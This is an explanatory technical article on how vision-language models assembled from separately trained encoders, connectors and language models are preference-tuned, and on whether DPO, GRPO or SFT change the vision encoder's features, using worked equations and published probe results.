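# Aligning composite models built from separately trained components

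## How a composite model is built and preference-tuned

A composite model is an AI model that developers assemble from separately trained networks. The most common kind answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns an image into a list of feature vectors, a small network called a connector maps those vectors into the language model's input space, and the language model writes the answer. (Many papers call the connector a projector, and Alibaba's Qwen Team calls it a merger.) Models that take in sound have the same design but use an audio encoder.

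Once the parts work together, developers usually preference-tune the model, training it on judgements about which of several answers is better. These judgements apply to the text of the answers, but whether an answer fits the image also depends on the encoder, which was trained earlier for another purpose and often stays frozen (its weights do not change) during preference tuning. So when developers say they have aligned such a model, meaning that it now behaves as they intend, it is not obvious which part they have changed.

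### From image to answer

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one open-weight model in enough detail to follow an input all the way through it. The example input here is a photograph $x$ of a room, 448 pixels on each side, and the question $q$, "Are there curtains on the window?"

The encoder $E$ divides the photograph into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels each. It is a vision transformer, a network whose layers update each patch's vector using the vectors of other patches. After 32 layers, it outputs one vector of 1,280 numbers per patch. Together, these vectors are the features $z = E(x)$.

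The connector $P$ joins the vectors of each 2 × 2 block of patches end to end and passes the result through a two-layer network. The network outputs one vector per block, the same length as the language model's word embeddings (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version). The whole photograph becomes 256 of these vectors, called visual tokens, $h = P(z)$.

From here on the language model processes visual tokens much as it processes words. They go straight into its context alongside the embedded question, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains in a walk through the same architecture, and the model then writes the answer $y$ one token at a time:

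$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, q) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h, q, y_{<t}), \qquad h = P(E(x))$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the composite model assigns to an answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written, and $\theta$ covers the weights of all three components. The language model receives the photograph only through those 256 vectors, so if they don't encode the pattern on the curtains, any answer about it is a guess.

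The components differ greatly in size. In the largest version of Gemma 4 (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026), a vision encoder with 550 million parameters feeds a language model with about 30 billion, so the encoder holds less than 2% of the weights.

Some models also have more than one route from encoder to language model. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, uses DeepStack, which takes features from three different depths of the encoder, sends each set through its own connector, and adds the results to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). For such a model, $h$ has to include both the input vectors and the three added sets of features. If an experimenter alters only the input vectors, visual information can still reach the language model through the other three routes. *Revisiting Change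 VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), which compares the Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 families on satellite images, reports that Qwen3.5 returned to a single route.

### The training stages

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) summarizes the usual curriculum as four stages: pretraining the vision encoder, aligning the connector, instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning.

Encoder pretraining typically uses captioned images. In the contrastive training that OpenAI's CLIP made standard, an image encoder and a text encoder learn together to give matching images and captions similar vectors and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors. Google's SigLIP encoders are trained the same way, but with a different loss. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) puts the training of SigLIP 2 at 40 billion image–text samples. This objective does not train the encoder to answer questions,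 let alone to answer them safely. The language model has usually learned from text alone.

Developers then freeze both large networks and train only the connector, so that $h$ falls in a region of the input space that the language model can use. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team trained the connector on about 67 billion tokens, mostly captions, visual knowledge and text recognition data. It then unfroze both networks and trained all three components together on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens.

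The order in which the components are trained varies. For Qwen2.5-VL, the team first trained the encoder against the language model for 1.5 trillion tokens, then trained the two together. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a different sequence for a model that also takes in sound. The team held the language model fixed and trained the image and audio sides separately, in each case training the adapter before the encoder. By the time preference tuning starts, the components are therefore separately trained only to a degree. The encoder in Qwen3-VL started as SigLIP 2 but has since gone through about two trillion tokens of joint training with a language model, so freezing it for preference tuning preserves features that language modelling has already shaped.

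Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good example answers. Instruction-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets and include many text-only examples. Qwen2.5-VL's had about 2 million entries, half of them text-only, and Qwen3-VL's had about 1.2 million, a third of them text-only.

### From a preference to a change in weights

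*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the two most common objectives for a model that takes images. Each training example holds an image $x$, a question $q$, a chosen answer $y^c$ and a rejected answer $y^r$. The question about curtains comes from the paper's data. Both answers to it are yes, but one adds that the curtains have a floral pattern and the other that they look white.

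SFT uses only the chosen answer and raises its probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid x, q)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pair, without a separate reward model:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c \mid x,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^c \mid x,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^r \mid x,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^r \mid x,q)}\right)$$

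Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before DPO, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given shift in probability changes $m$. At the first step the model and its copy are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. Then $m = 0.5$ and the loss is about 0.47.

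The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, because DPO depends only on the difference between the two changes. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of every word in the chosen answer, including those it shares with the rejected one. In the curtain example, much of the shared text cancels, leaving mostly the contrast between "floral" and "white". The image is the same for both answers, so it matters to the loss only through its effect on their probabilities.

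In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores given to answers it generates itself, rather than from ready-made pairs. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the scores usually come from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons. Another network, the value network, estimates what score to expect. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to better scores than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities to limit how far a single batch can move the model. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

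Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same image and question, gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and compares each answer with its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, again with clipping. If every answer in the group earns the same score, the group contributes no learning signal. The Qwen3-VL team selected data using similar logic, although it trained with another policy-gradient method, SAPO. It sampled 16 responses to each query, discarded multimodal queries that a strong preliminary model never got right, and, for each model being trained, removed queries with a pass rate above 90%.

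Qwen3-VL's developers used rules and code to score responses to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or locating an object. For open-ended tasks, they had a judge model compare the response with a reference answer. The judge was either Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which accepts images, or Qwen3, which accepts only text. When Qwen3 is the judge, the image can affect the score only through what the reference answer includes from it.

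### What developers freeze

All of these objectives depend on $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, q)$, and producing $y$ from $x$ uses all three components. Training on preferences about text can therefore change any of them, including the encoder if its weights are trainable and receive a gradient. Developers choose in advance which weights to train, and their choices vary.

The table gives the choices for several assembled models. Those for Gemma 3 and InternVL3 come from *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), which studies what individual encoder features represent. It uses these two models partly because their encoders had very different histories. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean model from Naver.

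| Model | Starting point of the encoder | Updates after joining the language model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP, 400M parameters | None | *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* |
| Gemma 4, except the 12B version | Google's own, 150M or 550M | None in pre-training | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Trained from scratch by the Qwen Team | Yes in pre-training; frozen in both SFT and DPO | *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* |
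| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2, 300M or 400M | Yes in pre-training; no setting published for SFT and reinforcement learning | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| InternVL3-14B | InternViT, 300M | Yes, in joint training | *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | Architecture of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | Yes, throughout training | *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* |

Qwen2.5-VL is the clearest case of a model whose encoder stayed frozen during preference tuning. Gemma 4 is probably another. The Gemma Team describes the encoders as frozen without qualification in its introduction, but specifies pre-training in its more detailed description. It based post-training on its approach for Gemma 3.

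Qwen3-VL is harder to classify, but one stage clearly trained only the language model. Between SFT and reinforcement learning, the team distilled it from a stronger teacher using only text. Because this stage used no images, the encoder and connector could not change, yet the team saw significant gains in reasoning on both text and multimodal tasks. Better answers about images are therefore not enough to show that a model's vision has improved.

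Academic work often freezes even more of the model. *Read Before You Use*, a November 2026 paper on visual memory, trained Qwen3-VL with SFT and then GRPO while keeping both the encoder and connector frozen. It trained only the language model's low-rank adapters, small added matrices that leave the original weights unchanged. The stated reasons were to concentrate the change on how the language model processes evidence, preserve the pretrained visual features, and save computation. By contrast, Song and colleagues trained every weight in both SFT and DPO, which allowed them to measure changes in the encoder.

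Evidence is mixed on whether training the encoder improves performance. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of ways to combine modalities, argues that a design in which no gradient reaches the encoder is simple to train but limits what the model can do across modalities, because the encoder cannot adapt to the language objective. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compared freezing strategies in the post-training of Qwen3-VL-8B and found little difference. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 68.63% with the encoder frozen throughout and 68.22% with it trained in two of three stages. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports a large improvement on multimodal tasks from training Gemma 4's encoder, but notes that ablations on models that generate answers have given conflicting results.

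The two results may well be compatible. EmbeddingGemma 2 turns inputs into vectors for search and comparison, and there was no particular reason to expect the old features to be ideal for this new task. Qwen3-VL's encoder, by contrast, had already adapted to question answering before post-training began. A nearly equal benchmark score doesn't show what tuning changed, because two models can reach it while relying on different weights.

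### Models trained jointly from the start

Several 2026 models are called "native multimodal", but the term covers quite different things. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses it for joint training on text and images, starting from an existing language model, Kimi K2. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video, but the model still has a distinct vision encoder that supplies visual tokens.

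Kimi K3's encoder, MoonViT-V2, has about 0.4 billion parameters. It started from random weights and learned together with the language model by predicting the next token. According to the model card for AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a repackaging of that encoder, starting from scratch avoided the gradient spikes that came with contrastively pretrained encoders at this scale. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no encoder. The Gemma Team trained it from scratch with a single matrix of 35 million parameters that maps patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model's input space. The model takes in raw audio in a similar way. Thinking Machines Lab also released its Inkling model without an encoder, but added one with 292 million parameters to Inkling 2 Small.

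That reversal fits the results of Brown and colleagues, who trained families of models from scratch on common data and gave each the same total compute, including any used to pretrain the encoder. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well on visual question answering as a separately pretrained one. With a backbone of 1.7 billion parameters, removing the encoder lowered the average score from 44.4% to 39.0%. Adding 0.4 billion parameters to the backbone to compensate did not help, but putting them into vision-only modules in its first eight layers raised the score to 45.0%. It seems that a model needs capacity reserved for vision, but that this capacity doesn't have to be trained separately or even sit in a separate network.

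Their largest model has 6.4 billion parameters, and they pretrained their encoders on the same images that the full models later used, so a released encoder trained on additional data could still perform better. Developers also still assemble models from separately trained parts. Brown and colleagues list Muse Glimmer, an on-device model from October 2026, among those that keep a pretrained encoder frozen. In jointly trained models, the architecture no longer marks where vision ends and answering begins, though one can still ask where that boundary lies.

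### Encoded and used

A model can "represent" the curtains, or a danger in the scene, in two senses, and experiments show that one can hold without the other.

In the first sense, information is *encoded* in some features if a simple classifier can recover it from them. The standard tool is the linear probe. An experimenter collects features $z$ for many labeled images, keeps the encoder fixed, and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label $k$ with the largest score $w_k^\top z + b_k$. High accuracy on new images means that $z$ contains the distinction between labels in an easily accessible form. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the distinction is absent, since $z$ might contain the information in a form that no linear classifier can pick out. Song and colleagues apply this method to encoders detached from their language models, using the object categories of the ImageNet dataset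 as labels.

Information is *used*, in the other sense, if changing it changes the answer. A probe cannot establish this, because the probe is the experimenter's addition and the language model may rely on nothing of the kind. One has to intervene. In activation patching the experimenter runs the model twice, say on the room with curtains and on a photograph $x'$ of the same room with a bare window, copies internal states from the run on $x$ into the run on $x'$, and checks the answer. With $s$ as a score such as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the effect is

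$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{x'}}{s_x - s_{x'}}$$

A value near 1 means the copied states were sufficient to restore the answer "yes", and a value near 0 means they made no difference. Ablation, which deletes or scrambles states, tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can disagree, for instance when several routes carry the same information and any one of them is enough.

*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) separates these kinds of evidence in a study of the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B. Probes and similarity measures suggested that the early layers act as an encoder. Corrupting the states at the image positions then showed that the output depended on them strongly through layer 22, near the middle of the network, and much less afterwards. By that point, the readout, the part of the computation that turns features into an answer, had already extracted the information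 it required. This establishes that the states were necessary up to that depth. Testing whether they were also sufficient would require activation patching, which the study leaves to later work.

Brown and colleagues give an example in which an encoder captured more information about object categories without improving the composite model's answers. They pretrained a contrastive encoder for increasing lengths of time, and the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet categories rose from 80.4% to 84.4%. They then put each version through identical multimodal training. The version with the shortest pretraining gave the best results on visual question answering. The comparison is loose, because the questions require much more than recognizing object categories and the encoders kept changing after the probe measurements.

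Preference tuning therefore raises two central questions. The first is whether training on the text of answers changes what $z$ and $h$ encode, so that a probe can recover details about the curtains or a hazard that it could not recover before. The second is whether training changes what the language model uses, so that the same visual tokens lead to a different answer. A model may learn to refuse dangerous requests, or to hedge when unsure, entirely through a change in use, while its encoder still produces nearly the same features for a safe scene and a dangerous one.

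## What tuning can change in a frozen or lightly tuned encoder

If an encoder's weights stay fixed, preference tuning cannot change the function $E$ that it computes. The photograph $x$, like every other image, therefore gives the same features $z = E(x)$ before and after tuning. Anything that depends only on $z$ is also unchanged. A linear probe for the pattern on the curtains assigns the same scores, and a new probe trained on the same labeled images reaches the same accuracy, apart from randomness in the fitting.

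When the encoder is frozen, only the processing after $z$ can change. If the connector $P$ is trainable, the visual tokens $h = P(z)$ may change. The connector cannot add information about the image, because two images with identical features get identical visual tokens whatever its weights, but it can make information easier to extract. Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1, and the label is whether they agree. A linear probe on the two features gets at most three of the four combinations right. A two-layer connector can output a single number indicating whether they agree, from which a linear probe can recover the label perfectly. Probe accuracy on $h$ can therefore rise while the encoder is frozen, so it matters whether the probe was fitted to $z$ or to $h$.

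If the connector is also frozen, $h$ is fixed, and tuning changes only the language model. Probes on the language model's hidden states can still give different results after tuning, even at the image positions, because tuned layers produce those states.

### When a frozen encoder's features still change

The result assumes that the encoder is a fixed function of the image and that it receives the same image, but neither assumption always holds.

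Some networks contain numbers that training updates without any gradient. Batch normalization, common in convolutional image networks, subtracts a mean from each channel of the features and divides by a standard deviation. During training it takes both from the current batch, and it also keeps running averages for later use. *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026) gives the update for the running mean after batch $e$:

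$$\bar\mu_e = (1-\rho)\,\bar\mu_{e-1} + \rho\,\mu(\text{batch}_e)$$

The running variance follows the same rule. With $\rho = 0.1$, a common value, the original statistics contribute only about 10% of the running values after 22 batches. Suppose a channel has the value 3, with a running mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so that it normalizes to 1. If training on new images moves the running mean to 2, the same value normalizes to 0.5, even though no weights have changed.

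Whether this happens depends on the software. In PyTorch, turning off gradients for a batch normalization layer doesn't stop its running statistics from updating while the layer is in training mode, according to a reply in the forum thread *BatchNorm with requires_grad=False and training=True in Validation*. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* treats evaluation mode as a separate setting from gradient tracking. In Keras, marking the layer as untrainable also stops its statistics from updating, as François Chollet (2020) explains in *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*. An encoder described as frozen may therefore still have features that changed during training.

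Updating a frozen encoder's normalization statistics can have a large effect. *K for the Price of 1* (2018) reports experiments that trained only the last layer of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on new datasets, which amounts to fitting a linear probe to frozen features. Readjusting the normalization statistics to the new data raised accuracy from 45.0% to 57.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday object categories, but lowered it from 51.4% to 43.6% on Stanford Cars. In *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022) froze the weights of an image network and trained a control agent on its features, but deliberately let the statistics keep updating. Updating the statistics helped the agent generalize in the hardest settings.

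This problem mainly affects convolutional encoders, and few current composite models are exposed to it. The encoder in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* uses RMSNorm, which scales each vector by its own root mean square and stores no running statistics. The layer normalization in standard vision transformers doesn't store any either.

An encoder may also take the question as an input. *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning* (Ganz, Kittenplon et al., 2024) replaces $E(x)$ with $E(x \mid q)$. Small trained networks map the question into the encoder's feature space, and the encoder's upper layers attend to it alongside the image patches. The encoder's original weights stay frozen. The same photograph then has different features when the user asks about the curtains than when the user asks about a lamp. With a frozen CLIP encoder, this raised the score on TextVQA, which tests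 reading text in images, from 40.2 to 45.0 for the smallest of three language models and from 48.0 to 50.3 for the largest.

In this design, the question's representation normally comes from the composite model's own language model, so tuning the language model can change $z$ for the same image and question even if no vision-side weight changes. *Steerable Visual Representations* (2026) describes a text-conditioned encoder without this dependence. Its text features come from a separate, frozen network, RoBERTa-Large, and reach the image features through added attention layers. Once those layers are trained, $z$ is fixed for any given image and prompt.

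Tuning can also change the encoder's inputs, as in agents that crop or zoom. *ZoomLynx* (2026) describes a model that can request an enlarged region of the image, look at the result, and then answer or zoom again. Suppose the window occupies 112 by 112 pixels of the 448-pixel photograph. In Qwen2.5-VL, that region yields 16 visual tokens, or 256 if it is enlarged to the full 448 pixels. If the original file had a higher resolution than the model first received, the new tokens can also contain detail that the old ones lacked. Preference tuning that makes the model zoom in on the window more often therefore changes the visual features available for the answer, even though the encoder is frozen.

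A model can learn which crops to request without passing gradients through the encoder. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) applies its reinforcement learning objective to the tokens the model generates, including zoom requests, and uses the returned crops as context. The encoder and connector were frozen during SFT but trainable during reinforcement learning, so the second stage could change both the crops and how the encoder and connector processed them.

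Evidence on how much the crops contribute is fairly discouraging. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to zoom and tested 21 checkpoints on six benchmarks, each with and without the tool. They split the change in accuracy with the tool into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}_{\text{also present without the tool}} + \underbrace{\Delta(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}})}_{\text{due to the tool}}$$

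The first part dominated. Within the second, training mostly reduced the errors that having the tool caused on questions the model could already answer, and made limited progress on questions it got wrong without the tool. *ViRA* (2026), which introduces another zooming agent, also notes that audits often find the returned crops matter little. A gain that persists without the tool must come from changed weights, but accuracy alone doesn't show which component's weights are responsible. An experimenter can compare tuned and untuned models on equal inputs by giving both the same crop. The *ZoomLynx* experiments did this by starting the base model and its SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learned variants from the same faulty crop.

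### The DPO gradient at the encoder

If the encoder is trainable, a preference between two texts can change it through the gradient. Let $\phi$ be the encoder's weights, and let $d$ be the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers:

$$d(z) = \log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid z, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y^r \mid z, q)$$

In the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, $m$ is then $\beta\,(d(z) - d_{\mathrm{ref}})$, with $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's fixed gap. The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so by the chain rule

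$$\nabla_\phi L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial d}{\partial z}$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the model learns the pair, to 0.38 at $m = 0.5$ and 0.05 at $m = 3$. The last factor, $\partial d/\partial z$, measures how sensitive the gap is to each feature. The Jacobian $\partial z/\partial\phi$ converts a desired change in features into a change in weights. Training software has to differentiate through the language model and the connector to compute $\partial d/\partial z$, but it need not update either. A developer could freeze both and use a text preference to train only the encoder.

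The sensitivity of the gap is itself a difference:

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid z,q)}{\partial z} - \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y^r \mid z,q)}{\partial z}$$

The two curtain answers open with the same words, so those words cancel here too, and DPO gives the encoder a gradient only from the point where the answers diverge, at "floral" and "white". SFT would also train the encoder on the presence of curtains.

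A preference pair gives the encoder no gradient if the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities does not depend on the image. Suppose the chosen answer is a politer version of the rejected one, and any change in the image shifts both log-probabilities by the same amount. Each log-probability may depend heavily on the image, but their difference $d$ doesn't, so $\partial d/\partial z = 0$.

This condition depends on the current model as well as the data. If the image does not affect the language model's relative probabilities for "floral" and "white", the sensitivity is again zero, even though a person would need the image to choose between them. DPO then cannot improve the encoder until the language model becomes sensitive to the relevant features. Conversely, a preference purely about tone will produce a gradient if the language model assigns polite wording a higher probability in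 some scenes than in others.

GRPO has a similar property. At its first update, before clipping has any effect, the gradient at the features is proportional to $\sum_i A_i\,\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid z,q)/\partial z$, ignoring any length adjustment or drift penalty. The advantages $A_i$ in a group sum to zero, so any sensitivity shared by all the sampled answers cancels out.

### A two-feature example

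A very small model lets us compare the two places where the same preference can act. The encoder is $z = Fx$, where $F$ is the identity matrix and $x = (1,\ 0.2)$. The first number in $x$ could represent the brightness of the room, and the second a faint trace of a floral pattern. We reduce the rest of the model to a gap $d = w \cdot z$ with $w = (0.1,\ 1.0)$, so the choice between "floral" and "white" depends mostly on the second feature. We set $\beta = 0.1$ and take one step of plain gradient descent with step size 1, using the starting model as the reference.

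At the start $d = 0.3$ and $m = 0$, so $\beta\,\sigma(-m) = 0.05$. The two possible updates are

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.05\,z, \qquad F \leftarrow F + 0.05\,w\,x^\top$$

The second changes the features by $0.05\,(x \cdot x)\,w = 0.052\,w$.

| | $w$ | $z$ | Gap $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.1, 1.0) | (1, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| Update only $w$ | (0.15, 1.01) | (1, 0.2) | 0.352 |
| Update only $F$ | (0.1, 1.0) | (1.0052, 0.252) | 0.3525 |

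The two updates produce almost the same gap but change the model in quite different ways. The update to $w$ is parallel to $z$, so it mostly increases the weight on whichever feature is already large. Here the weight on brightness grows by half, although brightness has nothing to do with the pattern. The update to $F$ shifts the features parallel to $w$, which amplifies the floral feature that the answer already depended on. In this linear case, tuning the encoder moves the features only along directions that the language model already uses, so if $w$ had been $(0.1,\ 0)$, the floral feature would not have moved.

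The shift also affects other images, such as $x' = (1,\ -0.2)$, which shows the same room with plain curtains. The new encoder maps $x'$ to $(1.0048,\ -0.152)$, so its floral feature has risen almost as much as the first image's. The difference in that feature between the two images has grown only from 0.4 to 0.404. Adding a second pair, in which "white" is the better answer for $x'$, cancels the common shift. With the gradients of both pairs summed, the floral feature becomes 0.204 for the first image and −0.204 for $x'$.

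Even then, the encoder has gained no information. The updated $F$ is still invertible, so every linear classifier on the old features has an exact equivalent on the new ones. Tuning has made one distinction larger relative to the rest. That can matter in practice because experimenters usually penalize large weights when they fit probes, and this penalty favors prominent features.

Real encoders are less orderly than the example because one weight in a nonlinear network influences many features. A step that raises the gap can therefore also move features that the language model ignores. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each weight's gradient separately, and its first step moves all weights with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. In the example, every entry of $F$ would increase equally, and the features would shift along $(1,\ 1)$ instead of $(0.1,\ 1)$. If the language model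 trains at the same time, $w$ changes, which also changes the direction of the encoder's next update.

### How light tuning limits the change

The simplest limit is the learning rate, which multiplies every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the floral feature in the example would have moved from 0.2 to 0.20052. Chollet's guide recommends a very low learning rate when unfreezing a pretrained network, because large updates on a small dataset quickly lead to overfitting. It also advises training any new layers first, since their random starting weights would otherwise cause large updates that destroy the pretrained features. The same reasoning applies to training a new connector before unfreezing the encoder.

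There is evidence that changing the encoder can hurt performance. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their image network instead of freezing it, the agent's score on a simulated walking task with unfamiliar backgrounds fell from 600 to 455.

Preference tuning tends to use particularly small learning rates. Song and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-6}$ for DPO and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for SFT, with no separate rate for the encoder. They cite InternVL2.5, whose rates were $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO and $4 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT, a 200-fold difference. They say DPO needs smaller steps partly because it processes two answers per example, which in effect doubles the batch.

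A rough calculation shows how far tuning can move the weights. Song and colleagues used 20,000 pairs in batches of 256, so one pass through the data takes about 78 updates. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so each weight can move by roughly 0.00008 in total. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a typical weight is around 0.03, so the change is below 0.3%. The features can change by a larger percentage. If all 1,000 weight changes push one output in the same direction, and the inputs have size 1, the output moves by 0.08, against a typical size of about 1. Later layers can then amplify or dampen the shift. A low learning rate makes large changes to the encoder unlikely, but it doesn't justify treating the encoder as frozen.

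Low-rank adapters impose another kind of limit. An adapter of rank $r$ replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a square layer 1,280 wide, as in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, a rank-8 adapter has 20,480 trainable parameters, compared with about 1.6 million in $W$. For an input $v$, the adapter adds $BAv$ to the layer's output. This addition is a combination of the same eight directions for every image, the columns of $B$, and it depends on $v$ only through eight weighted sums of its entries.

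Rank does not limit the size of the change, because multiplying $B$ by ten multiplies the addition by ten. A low-rank adapter may also be able to represent the update needed to learn a preference. In the two-feature example, the update to $F$ was $0.05\,w\,x^\top$, which has rank 1, so the smallest possible adapter could represent it in full. When developers put adapters in many layers, the final features can change in far more than eight directions because of the nonlinear steps between the adapters. The encoder's features are guaranteed to stay the same only when the adapters are confined to the language model, as in *Read Before You Use*.

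## How the vision encoder changes when preference tuning updates it

A preference about text can change a trainable vision encoder, but we can't tell from the gradient alone how far the features move or whether they become more useful. In the most direct test, Song and colleagues tuned composite models with SFT or DPO, then detached the vision encoders and tested them without their language models. The encoders from DPO did slightly better than those from SFT. It is harder to say whether they did better than before preference tuning, because the paper's tables leave out those earlier results.

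### Training the same model with SFT and DPO

The researchers joined SigLIP 2 encoders (86 million to 1 billion parameters) to Qwen2.5 language models (0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters) through a two-layer connector. In Stage 1, they trained the connector alone on 558,000 captioned images, then trained all weights on 3.2 million examples of question answering, dialogue and captioning. In Stage 2, they trained one copy of the model with SFT and another with DPO, keeping all weights trainable in both, on 20,000 examples drawn at random from a public preference dataset.

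Earlier studies typically compared a model before and after DPO, which leaves open whether any further training would have helped. Here, both copies of the model were trained on the same images, questions and chosen answers.

The team first tested the assembled models on 16 benchmarks. With the 3-billion-parameter language model and the SigLIP 2 Large encoder, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on reading text and charts and by 2.4 points on questions that depend on visual detail, but by only about 0.3 points on questions that rely more on knowledge. More than half of the 4.2 points came from ChartQA alone, where DPO scored 65.4 and SFT scored 55.1.

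This pattern suggested a change in the encoder, but benchmark scores can't separate such a change from changes in the language models. MMLU is a text-only exam that doesn't use the encoder, yet the model with 1.5 billion language parameters scored 46.8% on it after DPO and 34.7% after SFT. That 12-point gap must come from the language model.

The paper also compares SFT with PPO, using PPO code that keeps the encoder frozen. PPO scored 3.2 points higher on text and charts, its largest advantage in any group. The comparison is loose because PPO also used a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, but it suggests that a model can get better at reading charts without a better encoder.

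### Testing the encoder alone

The team tested the encoders themselves by fitting linear probes for ImageNet categories, using a random subset of 50,000 images to save time. The 400-million-parameter encoder (SigLIP 2 So400m), trained with the 3-billion-parameter language model, scored 1.83 points higher after DPO than after SFT. For SigLIP 2 Large, trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the gap was 1.96 points, at roughly 50.5% for DPO and 48.5% for SFT.

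These probes used features taken after the connector, which can make categories easier to recover even if the encoder hasn't changed. The appendix repeats the test on the encoder's own output, and DPO again does better. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the two kinds of tuning leave the encoder itself in different states.

The team used segmentation probes to test whether the features also encode where things are. They froze each encoder and trained a small two-layer network to label every patch of images from ADE20K, a dataset of annotated scenes. They tested six encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, with six random seeds each. DPO did better on all six encoders, by 1.08 points of recall for one large CLIP encoder and 0.71 for SigLIP 2 Large.

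A further experiment suggests that the advantage isn't specific to DPO. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with either SFT or GRPO, and this time probed the features before the connector. ImageNet accuracy was 52.01% after SFT and 53.94% after GRPO, and segmentation recall was 33.71% after SFT and 35.54% after GRPO. These figures compare GRPO with SFT rather than with the original model, so they don't establish that GRPO raised either score by two points.

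Encoders also did better when they had trained with larger language models. After DPO, SigLIP 2 So400m scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet if its language model had 7 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion. Song and colleagues suggest that larger language models give the encoder a more informative training signal. Part of the difference could come from the probe, because the connector outputs vectors of 3,584 numbers for the larger model and 896 for the smaller, matching the width of each model's word embeddings. Width can't explain the whole difference, since the trend also appears in the encoder-only probes. But each encoder had already gone through 3.2 million Stage 1 examples with its language model, so much of the effect may predate preference tuning.

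For individual training examples, including the question about curtains, the team also measured the size of each loss's gradient at each image patch's features. DPO's gradient was concentrated in regions relevant to the question, while SFT's was more scattered. When the request was to describe a whole photograph, both were spread out. These results are roughly what one would expect if wording shared by the two answers cancels in DPO. The evidence is limited to a handful of gradient maps, each made around the 20th step of training on a single example. The maps also show only where a loss acts on the features, not whether it improves them.

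### Moving the encoder to a new language model

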